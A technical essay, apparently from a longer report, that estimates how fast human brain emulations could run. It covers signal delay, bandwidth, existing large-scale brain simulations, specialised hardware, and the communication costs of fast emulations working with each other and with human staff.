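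Both pressures come from the economy that Hanson imagines. If an economy doubles every 20 years, roughly as the world economy does today, a 40-year career fits into one doubling at s = 2. A government that ran the first emulations inside a single secret project would also have little reason to care about conversation across a city. Hanson expects the first emulations to run near human speed, with a move to a thousand times that speed early in the new economy. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the speed a state would choose for its first hundred emulations.

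### The slow end of the range

Hanson has also estimated how slowly an emulation could run before slowing it further stopped saving money. According to *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015), he looked for the speed at which computing and memory cost about the same, and put it between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

The LessWrong post's figures imply that the computing and memory bills are equal at s = 4, far above the lower limit of Hanson's range. Part of this gap comes from the kind of memory. An emulation at human speed needs fast memory beside its processors, whereas an extremely slow one could keep its synapses on cheap disks. At the prices used earlier ($40,000 a month for cloud storage and $2 an hour for an H100), using disks would make the bills equal at roughly a two-hundredth of human speed. The rest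 of the gap must come from different assumptions about how much the brain computes and stores, or about what computing and memory cost. Hanson's range of proportional cost extends from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, but its lower half is no more certain than its upper half.

### Bostrom's ten thousand and million

Nick Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence* (2014) are often repeated alongside Hanson's. In chapter 3 he introduces "speed superintelligence", a mind that does what a human mind does but faster, and gives an emulation on fast hardware as the simplest example. He writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024) reproduces the passage in *On the potential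 of superfast minds*.

These consequences follow from the speeds, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. But in this passage Bostrom assumes the speeds without deriving them. He uses them to illustrate loosely what such a mind would be like. He has the fast mind watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem to last only an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed.

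Elsewhere in the chapter Bostrom does argue from hardware. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group, he holds that the components of digital minds would be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. The two million is close to the speed of light divided by 120 metres a second, so it is essentially Hanson's lower signal figure without the halving for circuit boards. The ten million matches a two-gigahertz clock set against neurons that fire at most 200 times a second. Both figures compare components, so to turn the ten million into the speed of a mind, Bostrom would need to know how many clock cycles it takes to emulate one firing. At 10,000 cycles, the speedup is only a thousandfold.

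### Other writers

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison for AI systems. It assumes that transistors switch billions of times a second, that the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second, and that one neural event might take a thousand transistor operations, which gives a speedup of at least 10,000. A thousand operations is a tenth of Hanson's allowance and less than a sixtieth of what the five-compartment neuron needs in 20 milliseconds.

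Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, say a successful emulation could run at a different speed from the original brain. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, expects emulations to run faster than humans if computing is abundant.

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) estimates that computers are about five orders of magnitude short of the hard limits on speed. Devices already switch in about a picosecond, and he puts the limit for ordinary matter near 10¹⁵ transitions a second, because faster transitions would each take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand.

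Sandberg does not apply this limit to emulations, but it can be used in Hanson's calculation. Ten thousand transitions at 10¹⁵ a second take 10 picoseconds, which would make the speedup two billion. For signals to cross the machine in time, it would have to shrink from 15 centimetres to about a tenth of a millimetre. A diamond cube of that size contains fewer than ten atoms for each bit of the 2.7 petabytes that the synapses occupy, and Sandberg expects storage to be limited to about one bit per atom. Heat would probably rule out such a machine, but even without that problem the speedup could not go far beyond a few billion.

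### Why the estimates differ

| Who | Speed relative to a human | What sets the figure | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong post | about 5 | delay between processors | present processors in a data centre |
| Hanson, *Variations* | 250 to 4,000 | what employers in an emulation economy would choose | cheap, mature emulation hardware |
| If Anyone Builds It | at least 10,000 (by division) | 1,000 transistor operations per neural event | present transistors |
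| Bostrom, as quoted by Milan | 10,000 and 1 million | nothing; he assumes both | unspecified fast hardware |
| Keith Henson, in *Henson On Ems* | 1 million, perhaps 100 million | clock rate, with one cycle per brain cycle | 10-centimetre cubes drawing 20 kilowatts, cooled by the ocean |
| Hanson, circuits, in *Scales* | 1.3 million | 10,000 cycles per firing | 1.5-picosecond circuits, one per neuron, with cheap cooling |
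| Hanson, signals, in *Scales* | 1.25 million to 300 million | signal speed | a machine the size of a brain |

Hanson's circuit estimate of 1.3 million times human speed falls close to the LessWrong post's estimate of about 5 when its premises are changed one at a time. Using the H100's clock instead of a 1.5-picosecond circuit lowers it to 4,000. Assuming 69,000 cycles per firing instead of 10,000 then lowers it to about 580. Replacing the 86 billion separate circuits with 20,000 chips that each handle 4.3 million neurons lowers it further to about four, as the LessWrong post's central figures imply. The signal calculation falls from 1.25 million for a machine the size of a brain to 1,250 for one that fills a hall, and delays in chips and switches lower it further.

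Hanson describes hardware that someone might build for emulations after decades of further progress, while the LessWrong post describes chips on sale now, so the lower estimates don't show that he miscalculated. Anyone who quotes the million as a forecast for the first emulations is ignoring the future hardware it assumes.

The circuits have more room to improve than the signals. Sandberg fitted S-shaped growth curves to the historical record of computing per dollar and found a 95% probability of at least a 100,000-fold improvement before growth ends. His data came from a 2006 study, so some of that improvement has already happened. If all of it still lay ahead, the arithmetic for one unit of speed, which now rents for about $10,000 an hour, would cost ten cents an hour, and an emulation at s = 1,000,000 would cost $100,000 an hour. Signals already travel close to the speed of light. Once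 the chips and switches add as little delay as possible, the delays inside an emulation can be shortened further only by building a smaller machine.

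## How signal delay inside the emulated brain limits its speed

A spike computed on one processor can change the voltage of a neuron stored on another, so the processors running an emulation have to keep exchanging results. Each exchange takes time, and a faster emulation has less time for it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the resulting ceiling at about five times human speed on present hardware, assuming a particular number of processors. Running an emulation on more processors would probably make it faster, but the same stock of processors would then produce fewer total years of thinking.

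### The time-step budget

A simulation with time steps of 0.1 millisecond moves the whole brain forward by that amount, exchanges spikes, and then starts the next step. At human speed each step may take 0.1 millisecond of real time, or 100 microseconds. At speed factor s the budget is

time per step = 100 / s microseconds.

If an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and runs s times as fast as a human brain, all the arithmetic and communication for each step must fit into 100/s microseconds of real time. That is 10 microseconds at s = 10 and 1 microsecond at s = 100. At s = 1,000 it is 0.1 microseconds, in which a signal at half the speed of light travels 15 metres.

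The LessWrong post applies this budget to 20,000 H100s, the number its central case needs for memory. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes 345 operations a step, for a total of 1.5 billion operations per chip. At 130 trillion operations a second, this takes about 11 microseconds. At s = 5 the budget is 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for handling spikes and sending them to other chips. At s = 10 the budget is shorter than the time the arithmetic takes. At s = 100 it is about as long as one round trip across the network, and the post concludes that no number of processors would leave any time for computing.

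A ceiling of five is somewhat high for 20,000 processors. The 11-microsecond figure assumes that the chip works at its peak rate with 16-bit numbers, although the author also says that voltages near the firing threshold need more precision. With 32-bit numbers, the same arithmetic takes about 22 microseconds, which lowers the ceiling to 4.5 even without counting the time to send spikes. The 11 microseconds also leave out the work at the synapses. The author's estimate of 5,000 processors per unit of speed includes that work, and it implies 25 microseconds a step on 20,000 processors, which lowers the ceiling to 4.

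### Adding processors, and Amdahl's law

The post keeps the number of processors at 20,000 because adding more would make each emulation more expensive, which is a sound economic reason but doesn't make five a physical limit. With 200,000 processors, each would hold a tenth as many neurons and finish its arithmetic in 2.5 microseconds instead of 25.

The time for an exchange does not shrink in the same way. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the consequence. If a fraction f of a computation gains nothing from additional processors, N processors speed up the whole by a factor of

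1 / (f + (1 − f) / N).

As the number of processors N grows, the speedup approaches 1/f, where f is the serial fraction of the computation. A computation that is 5% serial can run at most 20 times as fast as it would on one processor.

Applying the law requires the time an exchange takes. Feng and colleagues report a measured latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop between nodes of LineShine, the supercomputer on which they simulated a whole brain. In a machine with tens of thousands of processors, a message usually needs several hops, so suppose an exchange takes three, or about 3 microseconds. On 20,000 processors a step then takes 28 microseconds, of which the exchange is 11%. Adding processors can speed this up at most about ninefold (28/3), which raises the speed factor from 3.6 to no more than 33.

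Adding processors can speed up a simulation less than Amdahl's law predicts, because the time spent exchanging data may rise with the number of processors. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, simulated the cortical microcircuit, a standard test model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They used Graphcore chips, which place fast memory beside each computing core. The model ran at 22.7 times real time on four chips, but at no more than 15.6 times on eight. It needs so little arithmetic that keeping its data close together matters more than having additional cores.

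### Exchanging spikes less often

The budget assumes that processors exchange spikes at every step, which they may not need to do. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and cross a synapse, and the simulator stores this delay with each synapse. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that simulators usually use the delay to exchange spikes less often. Each processor works on its own for as long as the shortest delay in the network, and then all of them exchange their accumulated spikes. The receiving processor keeps a buffer with a slot for each coming time step, and adds each spike to the slot for the step when it should take effect.

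If an exchange takes L microseconds and happens every k steps, each step carries only L/k of it. With T microseconds of arithmetic per step, the speed factor is

s = 100 / (T + L / k).

The gain depends on the shortest delay. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran, a spike broadcast is delayed by 75.7 steps on average and by at most 354, but the shortest delay is one step. The rule, strictly applied, therefore gives k = 1, and there is no gain. A careful emulation might do better, because a chemical synapse takes a few tenths of a millisecond to pass on a signal, even between neighbouring neurons. A shortest delay of half a millisecond would give k = 5.

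Gap junctions could be a problem here because they carry electrical current directly from one neuron to another, without synaptic delay. Zanichelli and colleagues list them among the features whose importance for an emulation nobody yet understands. If they matter, the simulator has to put the coupled neurons on the same processor or exchange their voltages at every step.

The table below divides the two million H100-equivalents from the earlier example among 100 emulations or ten, or gives them all to one. It assumes that the arithmetic takes 25 microseconds on 20,000 processors, that this time falls in proportion as processors are added, that an exchange takes 3 microseconds, and that the network has enough capacity for the traffic. Nobody has measured the speeds in the table.

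| Processors per emulation | Emulations | Speed factor, exchanging every step | Thinking-years per year | Speed factor, exchanging every 5 steps | Thinking-years per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 360 | 3.9 | 390 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 18 | 180 | 32 | 320 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 31 | 31 | 118 | 118 |

If the computing needed rose in proportion to speed, every row would give 400 thinking-years. With 20,000 processors per emulation, the total is close to that, and exchanging signals less often barely helps because arithmetic takes up most of each step. With 200,000, the state loses between 20% and 55% of its thinking-years, and if it runs a single emulation on the whole stock, it loses between 70% and 92%. When exchanges happen every five steps, the single emulation still thinks 30 times as fast as each of the hundred, so a state that cares only about finishing the longest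 chain of dependent steps quickly might accept the loss.

Simulators can also exchange spikes while they do the arithmetic. *CORTEX* (2024) describes a simulator for Fugaku that reserves one thread of each process for communication while the other threads work through spikes that arrived earlier and whose delays have not yet run out. Feng and colleagues use the delays more fully. Their program first sends the spikes that must leave in the current step, then uses any remaining capacity to send spikes that are not due until later. If the overlap were perfect, a step would take as long as the slower of the two activities, not their sum, and the 118 in the table would rise to 167.

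A bolder method is to compute ahead and correct mistakes afterwards. The simulator in *OACM* (2026) synchronises its processors every k steps instead of every step and rolls back within each window. The gain depends on how often a processor has to redo its work, which might be very often on a human-scale machine. With 170 trillion synapses on 20,000 processors, each synapse firing once a second, every processor handles about 850,000 synaptic events per step. Only events that arrive too late force a correction, but even a small share of 850,000 is a large number of events.

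Long connections are the easiest to accommodate. A fast fibre takes 1.25 milliseconds, or more than twelve time steps, to carry a spike 15 centimetres. At s = 100 the machine has 12.5 microseconds to deliver that spike, enough for about eleven hops. Short connections are harder because, however the neurons are divided among processors, some close neighbours will be on different ones, and their signals have to cross the network almost at once.

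The argument that s = 100 leaves no time for computing therefore holds only if processors exchange spikes at every step. If the shortest delay is five steps and the exchange overlaps perfectly with computing, a 3-microsecond exchange limits s to 167. To run much faster than that, the owner would need a faster network or a way to keep all the short connections within single processors.

### The argument under "The Duplicator"

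Readers of Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator*, an essay on how instant copying of people would affect the economy, debated these limits in the comments. One commenter expected owners to run a few fast emulations and thought no large part of simulating a brain had to be done serially. The commenter proposed dividing the simulated brain into small cubes and assigning each to a machine that exchanges data only with the machines holding the six adjacent cubes. The commenter guessed that a million machines might run the simulation about 500,000 times as fast as one machine.

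Another reader objected that communication between neurons is a serial bottleneck. Once each neuron has its own processor, that processor spends almost all its time waiting for input, and more hardware is only useful for running more brains. Such hardware may be close. The reader noted that systems built from Loihi, a research chip whose circuits imitate neurons, already contain 100 million hardware neurons. The proposer of the cubes had not known that so much parallel hardware existed, and became less sure that the first emulations would be few and fast.

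A third participant was more worried about bandwidth, the amount of data a machine can send and receive per second, and gave an example with invented numbers. An emulation at human speed needs ten units of computing and one unit of data a second, and a machine can supply ten of each. Doubling the speed takes two machines, and each has to receive all the data in half the time, so total traffic rises to four units a second. The participant concluded that nothing is gained beyond about three times human speed. That doesn't quite follow from the numbers, because at s times human speed each of the s machines receives s units a second, so a capacity of ten should be enough up to ten times human speed. But total traffic does grow with the square of the speed if every machine needs all the data.

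The proposer replied that a machine needs only the data that comes in through the faces of its cube, because signals in the brain have to travel through the space between neurons, at tens of metres a second. The reader who had raised the bandwidth problem agreed that this would ease it a good deal, but added that smaller cubes have more surface for their volume. With a thousand times as many cubes, each has a thousandth of the neurons and a hundredth of the surface, so the traffic per neuron is ten times as large.

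Neither side used real figures for the brain, and these weaken the case for the cubes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, so each of a million cubes would be about a millimetre across, and the fastest fibres cross a millimetre in about 9 microseconds. A spike that passes from machine to machine at 1.07 microseconds a hop would therefore arrive late if the emulation ran at more than about eight times human speed. With 20,000 cubes, each nearly 4 millimetres across, the limit rises to about 30 times human speed. A speedup of 500,000 with a million cubes would require each hop to take 18 trillionths of a second, in which a signal covers less than 3 millimetres. That is possible only if the machines are tiny and packed together, as in the brain-sized hardware that Hanson assumes for his million. On a present-day network, long-range spikes should go directly to their destination instead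 of through the cubes in between.

Bandwidth can limit the speed of an emulation running on 20,000 processors. If the owner spreads neurons across them at random, each neuron's 2,000 or so synapses sit on about 1,900 different processors, and every spike has to go to all 1,900 processors. At one spike per neuron per second and 4 bytes per message, each processor sends 33 gigabytes a second at human speed. An H100 in a large cluster typically has a network link of about 50 gigabytes a second, so the emulation could run at most about 1.5 times human speed.

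Putting connected neurons on the same processor, or close by, reduces the traffic. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons that used brain scans to estimate which regions connect. Only 0.72% of the possible pairs among some 24,000 small blocks of brain tissue were connected, or about 170 partners per block. If a spike then had to reach about 200 processors instead of 1,900, the ceiling would be near 15 at one spike a second and near 5 at three. Scans of this kind miss thin fibres, so the true number of partners is probably higher. In the same map, only two-sevenths of the connections in the cortex stay within a block, which suggests that the brain's connections are not mostly local.

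Bandwidth is less of a problem for much larger machines. A spike never has to reach more processors than the neuron has synapses, so beyond a few thousand processors the traffic per spike levels off while the number of network links keeps growing. With two million processors, each would hold 85 million synapses and receive at most 340 megabytes a second at human speed. Its network link would allow about 150 times human speed, even with neurons placed at random.

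That calculation assumes that network links run at their top rate, which they approach only with packets of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues found that the average message in their whole-brain simulation carried 357 bytes. Against a target packet size of 8 kilobytes, such messages would use about 4.4% of the bandwidth. Their program therefore bundles spikes that share the next stage of their route and forwards the bundles from node to node. Bundling saves bandwidth but adds hops, so it works best for spikes with long delays. Faster emulations send even smaller messages because they spread the brain over more processors. With two million processors, each would hold 43,000 neurons, and only about four of those would fire in any one step.

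### How fast existing simulations run

No simulation has tested these speed limits at human scale, because large simulations run far below human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

The best-documented case is the Fudan simulation, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and runs on 14,012 graphics processors. Its often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies when neurons fire about 30 times a second. At 15 spikes a second, Lu and colleagues needed 78.8 seconds to simulate each second of brain time, and at 7 spikes they needed 65. Real neurons fire less often than that on average, but lower rates would not help much. Extending the trend to a brain with no spikes still leaves about 50 seconds of work that doesn't depend on spikes.

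Lu and colleagues attribute this run's long computing time to memory access and the volume of spike packets. Network latency was not the bottleneck. The run took 65 seconds to simulate one second in time steps of 1 millisecond, so each step took 65 milliseconds, enough for some 60,000 network hops. Much better software or hardware could therefore bring a simulation like this one much closer to human speed before latency mattered.

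The long time step also made the run easier than an emulation would be. It relaxes the budget tenfold, but Lu and colleagues found that after one simulated second the neurons' voltages were off by around 5% compared with a run using a step a thousand times shorter, and such errors tend to grow with time. They accept this for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but it would hardly be acceptable in an emulation that has to think for years. Their model also leaves out synaptic delays and learning, and treats each neuron as a single point.

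Detailed neurons need far more hardware. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku as one of the largest with biophysically realistic neurons. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the flow of ions through them. Dueweke doesn't give the simulation's speed, but Feng and colleagues report that it ran 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. At that density, a human brain would need 1.4 billion nodes, nearly 9,000 times as many as Fugaku has.

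The simulations that run fast are small or have few connections. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a cat-scale model of the cerebellum, with a billion neurons, that ran in real time in 2019 on Shoubu, a supercomputer with 1,280 processors. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but it is much easier to simulate than the cortex because its neurons have only about 85 synapses each, in a regular, repetitive layout, while a cortical neuron has thousands. The same paper lists a human-scale cerebellum model with 68 billion neurons, which took all 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer.

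Schöfmann and colleagues collected the best published speeds for the cortical microcircuit on each kind of hardware. The table lists these alongside the larger runs. The last column gives the real time each simulation took per 0.1 millisecond of brain time, which would be 100 microseconds at human speed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Real time per 0.1 ms of brain time |
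|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/119 to 1/65 | 6.5 to 12 ms |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 32 graphics processors | 1/15 | 1.5 ms |
| Cat-scale cerebellum, *Digital Twin Brain* | 1 billion | 1,280 processors | 1 | 100 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2019 | 77,000 | SpiNNaker, many small processors | 1 | 100 µs |
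| Cortical microcircuit, 2024 | 77,000 | 1 reprogrammable chip | 1.3 | 79 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2022 | 77,000 | 2 server nodes | 1.9 | 53 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2023 | 77,000 | 1 consumer graphics card | 3.7 | 27 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2026 | 77,000 | 8 Graphcore chips | 15.6 | 6.4 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2023 | 77,000 | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 20 | 5 µs |
| Cortical microcircuit, 2026 | 77,000 | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 4.4 µs |

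Over seven years the microcircuit's best speed rose about 23-fold. Researchers who build these models want them to run at 100 times real time, mostly to follow learning over simulated hours and days. They have not reached that speed even with the microcircuit, which has less than a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. The macaque model has about 54 times as many neurons as the microcircuit and runs at a fifteenth of real time, although on older processors and with different software.

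### Hardware built for simulating brains

Several groups have built machines specifically for networks of spiking neurons. The reprogrammable chips in the table (FPGAs) have circuits that engineers can rewire for one task. The 35-board system, called neuroAIx, is fast because it has a router that only delivers spikes. Such designs are less flexible, since a different neuron model or network often requires redesigning the circuit. That could be a serious drawback for the first emulations, whose builders will probably still be correcting their neuron models.

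SpiNNaker, which uses many small, simple processors, has a different weakness. Its designers planned for time steps of 1 millisecond. With steps of 0.1 millisecond, it at first ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after its programmers redistributed the synaptic work specifically for this model.

BrainScaleS-2 is an analogue chip whose circuit voltages follow the equations of a neuron directly, so no processor has to calculate them step by step. These circuits react much faster than living cells, so the chip runs faster than biology by design. But according to Schöfmann and colleagues, a chip has only 131,072 synapses, and each neuron circuit accepts only 256, whereas neurons in the microcircuit have 3,880 on average. The microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. By the same count, a human brain would need 1.3 billion, and spikes travelling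 between them would still face the same delays as in any other machine.

A fruit fly's brain is small enough to avoid most of this. The fly model that Eon Systems used has 50 million synapses, a sixth as many as the microcircuit, and each of the four Graphcore chips held about 75 million of the microcircuit's synapses. Judging by synapses alone, the fly model would fit on one chip and need no network between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-scale nervous system. High speeds for a fly are therefore weak evidence of how fast a human emulation could run, because a human emulation has to be spread over thousands of chips whatever their design.

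Scaling up the Graphcore result gives a rough estimate for a human-scale machine built for speed. At 75 million synapses a chip, 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million chips. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If human neurons fired as often as those in the microcircuit, about three times a second, the chips would draw about 7 megawatts at human speed and about 160 megawatts at 22.7 times that speed. A large data centre can supply that much power, but these figures exclude the network and the host computers.

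Whether the 2.3 million chips could keep up that speed depends mostly on the network. At 22.7 times human speed, a step lasts 4.4 microseconds, and an exchange of three hops would take 3 microseconds. The four chips in the experiment spent the whole step on a model that fitted entirely within them, so a larger machine that exchanged spikes at every step would have to run more slowly. Exchanging spikes every five steps would give the network 22 microseconds, which looks sufficient. A human-scale machine at roughly 20 times human speed is therefore plausible with technology close to today's, but only for point neurons that do not learn. Five-compartment neurons and changing synapses would need more arithmetic and memory, so the owner would have to accept a slower emulation or buy even more hardware.

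## How distance and waiting limit fast emulations that work with others

An emulation that works with others has to cope with the delays inside its own brain and also wait for their answers, and the wait seems longer the faster the emulation runs. An earlier paper by Sandberg states the general principle that delays between the parts of a system appear longer from the inside as the system processes information faster. A research group is such a system, and its slowest parts are usually people and machines.

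### How far apart two emulations can talk

A conversation feels natural when the pause before a reply is too short to matter. Hanson takes reaction time as the threshold, and expects emulations to meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as signal delays stay below it. Suppose reaction time is 0.1 second of subjective time. For an emulation at speed factor s, that is 0.1/s seconds of real time. If two emulations are a distance D apart, a signal travelling at the speed of light, c, needs 2D/c to go there and back. The conversation therefore feels natural if 2D/c is at most 0.1/s, which means

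D ≤ (c × 0.1 second) / (2s).

Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so the limit is 15,000 kilometres divided by s. At s = 1,000 it is 15 kilometres, the figure Hanson gives. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, according to Sandberg, so the limit there is about 30% shorter. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the distance rule as D < t/c, where t is the time for a signal and its answer, but this must be a mistake for D < ct/2.

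| Speed factor (s) | Longest round trip | Distance at the speed of light | Distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 15,000 km | 10,500 km |
| 5 | 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,100 km |
| 30 | 3.3 ms | 500 km | 350 km |
| 100 | 1 ms | 150 km | 105 km |
| 1,000 | 0.1 ms | 15 km | 10.5 km |
| 10,000 | 10 µs | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 µs | 15 m | 10.5 m |

The last two rows are optimistic because they count only signal travel time. One hop between nodes of the LineShine supercomputer takes 1.07 microseconds, so at s = 10,000 nine hops would use up all the time allowed for a round trip. At s = 1,000,000 a single hop would take ten times as long as the rule allows.

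The longest acceptable delay is a matter of judgment. Keith Henson accepts a round trip of two subjective seconds, as on a poor telephone line, which makes every distance in the table 20 times longer. In the passages that *Henson On Ems* quotes, he therefore lets emulations at a million times human speed be 300 metres apart. He arranges his 10-centimetre cubes in a single layer around a sphere of that diameter and gets a community of up to 28 million. The number of cubes grows with the square of the distance, so the table's stricter limit, with a sphere 15 metres across, would leave about 70,000. That would still be far more than a research project needs, provided that anyone can build such cubes.

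Keith Henson also says that at this speed a round trip to the other side of the Earth would seem to take three days, which is about twice too long. His article, *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, gives 2/15 of a second as the time light takes to circle the planet, which would seem like a day and a half at s = 1,000,000.

### Hardware on several sites

Conversation tolerates much longer delays than a brain does, so an owner with several sites would keep each emulation within one site and spread only the group across them. Spreading the group helps with power, since the two million H100-equivalents of the earlier example would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, more than many sites can supply. It also helps with security, since a rival can attack one site more easily than five.

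At the speeds that present hardware might allow, emulations could be far apart with little effect on conversation. A hundred emulations at s = 4 could talk normally across 2,600 kilometres of fibre. The two main American laboratories for designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, are about 1,400 kilometres apart, and a direct fibre between them would allow natural conversation up to about s = 7. Real cables take detours, which lowers the limit somewhat. At s = 30 the sites would have to be within 350 kilometres of each other, and at s = 1,000 they would have to be in the same town.

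Emulations that are too far apart to talk can still write. At s = 1,000, an answer from 1,400 kilometres away arrives after 13 subjective seconds, and one from the far side of the Earth after about three minutes. Most people wait longer than that for a reply to an email. In *Henson On Ems*, a reply to Keith Henson, Hanson points out that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that the distance people could commute in an hour shaped cities more than the distance they could talk across. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, expects emulations at different speeds to rely on messages more than on conversation. Distance is therefore a weak argument against speed, at least for a group that can divide its work into pieces large enough to discuss in writing.

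When work does need constant talk, emulations can move closer together. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that fast minds who want long conversations might benefit from this, and that a work team might live in computers in the same building. He adds that light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so a mind at s = 1,000,000 would need about as much subjective time to cross the globe as a human passenger does now.

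That comparison leaves out the time needed to transfer the emulation's data. A two-petabyte emulation takes almost two days to send over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second. The owner would pause the emulation during the transfer, so it would notice nothing, but colleagues running at s = 1,000 would wait five subjective years. The owner could shorten the transfer by keeping an older copy at the destination and sending only what has changed since that copy was made.

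### A team of fast emulations against one

A single fast emulation has nobody to wait for, while a team loses time to every exchange between its members. *Superintelligence 5* lists this among the main differences between raising intelligence through speed and raising it through numbers. A team on a single site loses most of this time to members explaining things to each other, which would take them as much of their own time at any speed, and little of it to signal delay. If ten emulations share the two million processors and run at about 32 times human speed, the highest estimate for such a division, they can talk naturally across more than 300 kilometres. The same rule would confine a team to one large campus only at around s = 10,000.

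On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares two ways to do a pair of tasks that depend on each other. Two emulations can do one task each and talk periodically, or one faster emulation can do both. The single emulation's skills fit each task less well, and it loses time switching between them. Hanson thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting when coordination matters enough, as in key design work and management. He finds it tempting to have one very fast emulation write all the parts of a large and intricate software project.

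### Why speeds would cluster

When emulations running at different speeds talk, the faster one has to wait. If one runs at s₁ and the other at a lower speed s₂, an hour of conversation for the slower one lasts s₁/s₂ hours for the faster one. Hanson's neighbouring standard speeds differ by a factor of eight, so that hour would last eight. Emulations that often talk to each other therefore do better at the same speed, and those that often talk to humans do better near human speed. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives this as his reason for expecting standard speeds. In the book, he adds that cities might divide into regions for different speeds.

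Some emulations have to work with others that run at different speeds. Hanson puts managers at the faster speeds, partly because a faster mind can out-think the others in a negotiation. He suggests that all of a firm's front-line managers might report to one very fast boss. For meetings, each manager would move briefly to faster hardware and run at the boss's speed. Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that this switch could be expensive.

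On the figures used so far, speeding a worker up to meet a faster boss would take little time at moderate speeds. Suppose the state runs most of its emulations at s = 3.9, on 20,000 processors each, and one boss at s = 32, on 200,000. These are the more favourable speeds estimated for those numbers of processors, and their ratio is close to Hanson's eight. If the worker stays at its own speed, an hour's meeting takes 15 minutes of real time, which is eight subjective hours for the boss. If the worker moves up to the boss's speed, the meeting takes two minutes of real time. Each of the worker's processors has to send 80 gigabytes through a link of about 50 gigabytes a second, which takes under two seconds each way. The boss waits less than two subjective minutes for both moves together.

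The state also needs a second set of 200,000 processors for visitors to run on, which leaves 1.6 million for 80 workers. For every 40 hours of a worker's time, the boss has about 330 hours, enough to spend four with each worker. If the visitors' processors are always in use, the arrangement yields around 370 thinking-years a year, compared with 390 for a hundred workers without a boss.

At s = 1,000 the same method works badly, because the boss would wait about 50 subjective minutes during the three seconds of copying. The owner would have to copy the visitor in advance and send only the latest changes just before the meeting.

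The secret project has a reason to run its workers slowly, since the same two million processors yield about 390 thinking-years a year at s = 3.9 and only 320 at s = 32. This is a better reason than Hanson's, conversation across a city, which hardly applies inside one secret project. If the computing an emulation needs were strictly proportional to its speed, an owner could replace 80 workers at s = 4 with ten at s = 32, and nobody would have to change hardware for a meeting.

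### Waiting for human staff

An emulation's human colleagues still work at human speed. A one-day wait for a technician's result lasts four subjective days for an emulation at s = 4, a month at s = 32 and 2.7 years at s = 1,000. The owner can store the emulation during the wait and give its processors to another emulation, but the work still takes a day longer. A fast emulation that needs an answer from a human after every hour of its own thinking will finish barely sooner than a slow one.

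Live conversation is worse. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, so an emulation at s = 1,000 would wait about seven subjective minutes for each word. It could slow down to human speed for the meeting, but its work would stop, and for each hour of talk the project would lose 32 subjective hours at s = 32 and six subjective weeks at s = 1,000.

A few copies at human speed could act as go-betweens instead. Each would occupy 20,000 processors, or 1% of the state's stock, while the original kept working. Suppose a thousand technicians each need an hour of discussion a week. A go-between that sleeps at s = 4 gets eight hours of sleep in two, on the same processors, so it can be awake for about 150 of the week's 168 hours. If it spends 100 of those hours talking, the project needs ten go-betweens, which together use as much hardware as one emulation at s = 32. Hanson expects emulations to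 sleep fast because this allows one worker to cover a task almost continuously.

But a go-between falls behind its original. During an eight-hour shift, the original lives through 11 days at s = 32 and 11 months at s = 1,000. At the higher speed, the go-between would spend the afternoon discussing plans that the original had abandoned that morning. The owner can avoid much of this by making a fresh copy of the fast emulation for each meeting, which starts with everything the original knows. After the meeting, the owner can move the copy to fast hardware, where it writes its report without keeping the original waiting, and then end it. Bostrom expects that the first emulations will not be able to exchange memories as files, so the copy would have to report in words.

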